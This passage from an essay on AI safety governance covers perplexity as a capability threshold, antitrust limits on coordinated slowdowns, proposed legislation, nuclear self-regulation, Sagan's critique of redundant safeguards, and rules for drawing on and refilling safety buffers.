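N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a set of OpenAI's own code, and that a later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) says this range is a projection, not the limit he proposes.

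Perplexity gives developers a shared number that is hard to dispute, provided they use the same test text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the effort and reported a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models on OpenAI's test set, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But perplexity measures only what a model learns in its initial training. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might have missed nearly all the progress between them. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to combine several measures. Perplexity also measures only the load, so developers would need an equally clear measure of their ability to monitor models to know how much margin was left.

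US antitrust law is an obstacle to such private agreements. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged deal to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but say rivals may not agree to do so together (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Legislation would therefore avoid the antitrust problem, and it would also bind companies that had not signed an agreement.

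The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would do part of this. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak and wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

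Others object that such rules would entrench the leading companies. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. If mandatory tests cost $10 million per model, testing one model would take 0.02% of Anthropic's $47 billion annual revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), also complained that Amodei offered no plan for controlling the officials who would hold such power. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the companies' proposed agreement a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

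The cost objection is weaker if the rules cover only the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its safety obligations. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would even favour followers, who could catch up while the leader waits.

The worry about who writes the rules is harder to answer, and evidence from US aviation supports it. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes until 1978, and in 40 years it did not admit one new company to the group of major airlines. After Congress ended those controls, new airlines entered even though safety regulation continued. This suggests that a law should set safety conditions that any company can meet, and give nobody the power to decide how many competitors the industry needs.

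US nuclear operators have shown that firms in one industry can police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and compares the results in front of the other companies' chief executives. Its ratings also affect insurance costs. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that operators cooperated because they believed an accident at one plant could close them all. But most of them were then regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed their efforts. AI developers do compete for customers, so a rival's accident might bring them new business as well as new rules.

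### When another safeguard makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards, which seems an obvious alternative to protecting existing ones, can backfire. He was writing about proposals to put more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001.

An extra safeguard can itself cause a failure that defeats the rest. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for thieves, a site with five guards has a 0.5% chance of at least one traitor, and a site with 50 has a 4.9% chance. Safety equipment can also cause failures. In 1966 a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, blocked coolant and melted part of the fuel.

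People may also shirk when they know that someone else is checking, and managers who feel protected may take on more risk than the protection removes. If a new monitor halves the chance that a dangerous AI experiment goes badly wrong, but the developer then runs three times as many of them, the total risk rises by half.

Sagan shows how redundancy can fail to add safety, but not how often this happens. Redundancy usually helps a great deal. In the earlier example of two standby pumps, the second made total failure about 18 times less likely, even after allowing for common causes. Designers and managers can also reduce each of the problems he describes. Two pumps of different makes, in different rooms, are less likely to fail together. Managers can detect shirking by planting known faults, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays. Overcompensation is the hardest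 to prevent, because the manager who adds the safeguard is often the one who wants to use up the extra safety. The new monitor would have to come with a limit, such as a maximum number of dangerous experiments a month.

### Rules for using and refilling a buffer

A buffer is useless if nobody may draw on it. The economist Charles Goodhart told a story about a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take the traveller because a local rule requires one taxi to be waiting at the station at all times. But if staff can use a buffer whenever they are busy, it soon becomes part of normal capacity and is not available in an emergency. Organisations therefore need to write down who may use a buffer and for what.

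Organisations need a separate rule for refilling a reserve because the pressure that emptied it is usually still there. Suppose emergencies that use up the whole reserve come at random, once a year on average. The chance that the next emergency arrives before the reserve is full is 8% if refilling takes a month and 63% if it takes a year.

Bank regulators address both problems with one rule. Under international standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank must hold a capital buffer of 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets on top of its minimum. It may use the buffer to cover losses, but it must then restrict dividends and bonuses, more tightly as the buffer shrinks. Shareholders and managers, who would gain from leaving the buffer low, therefore pay for refilling it. The rule may have discouraged banks too strongly from using the buffer. When the pandemic began in 2020, regulators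 encouraged banks to use their buffers and keep lending, but many seemed reluctant, partly because they feared the restrictions and investors' reactions.

An AI developer could adapt this rule to its testers' time. For example, it could keep a tenth of their hours free for surprises and let only the head of safety release them. If the testers used those hours on a model that behaved strangely, the company would postpone its next launch until they had caught up on the work they had set aside.
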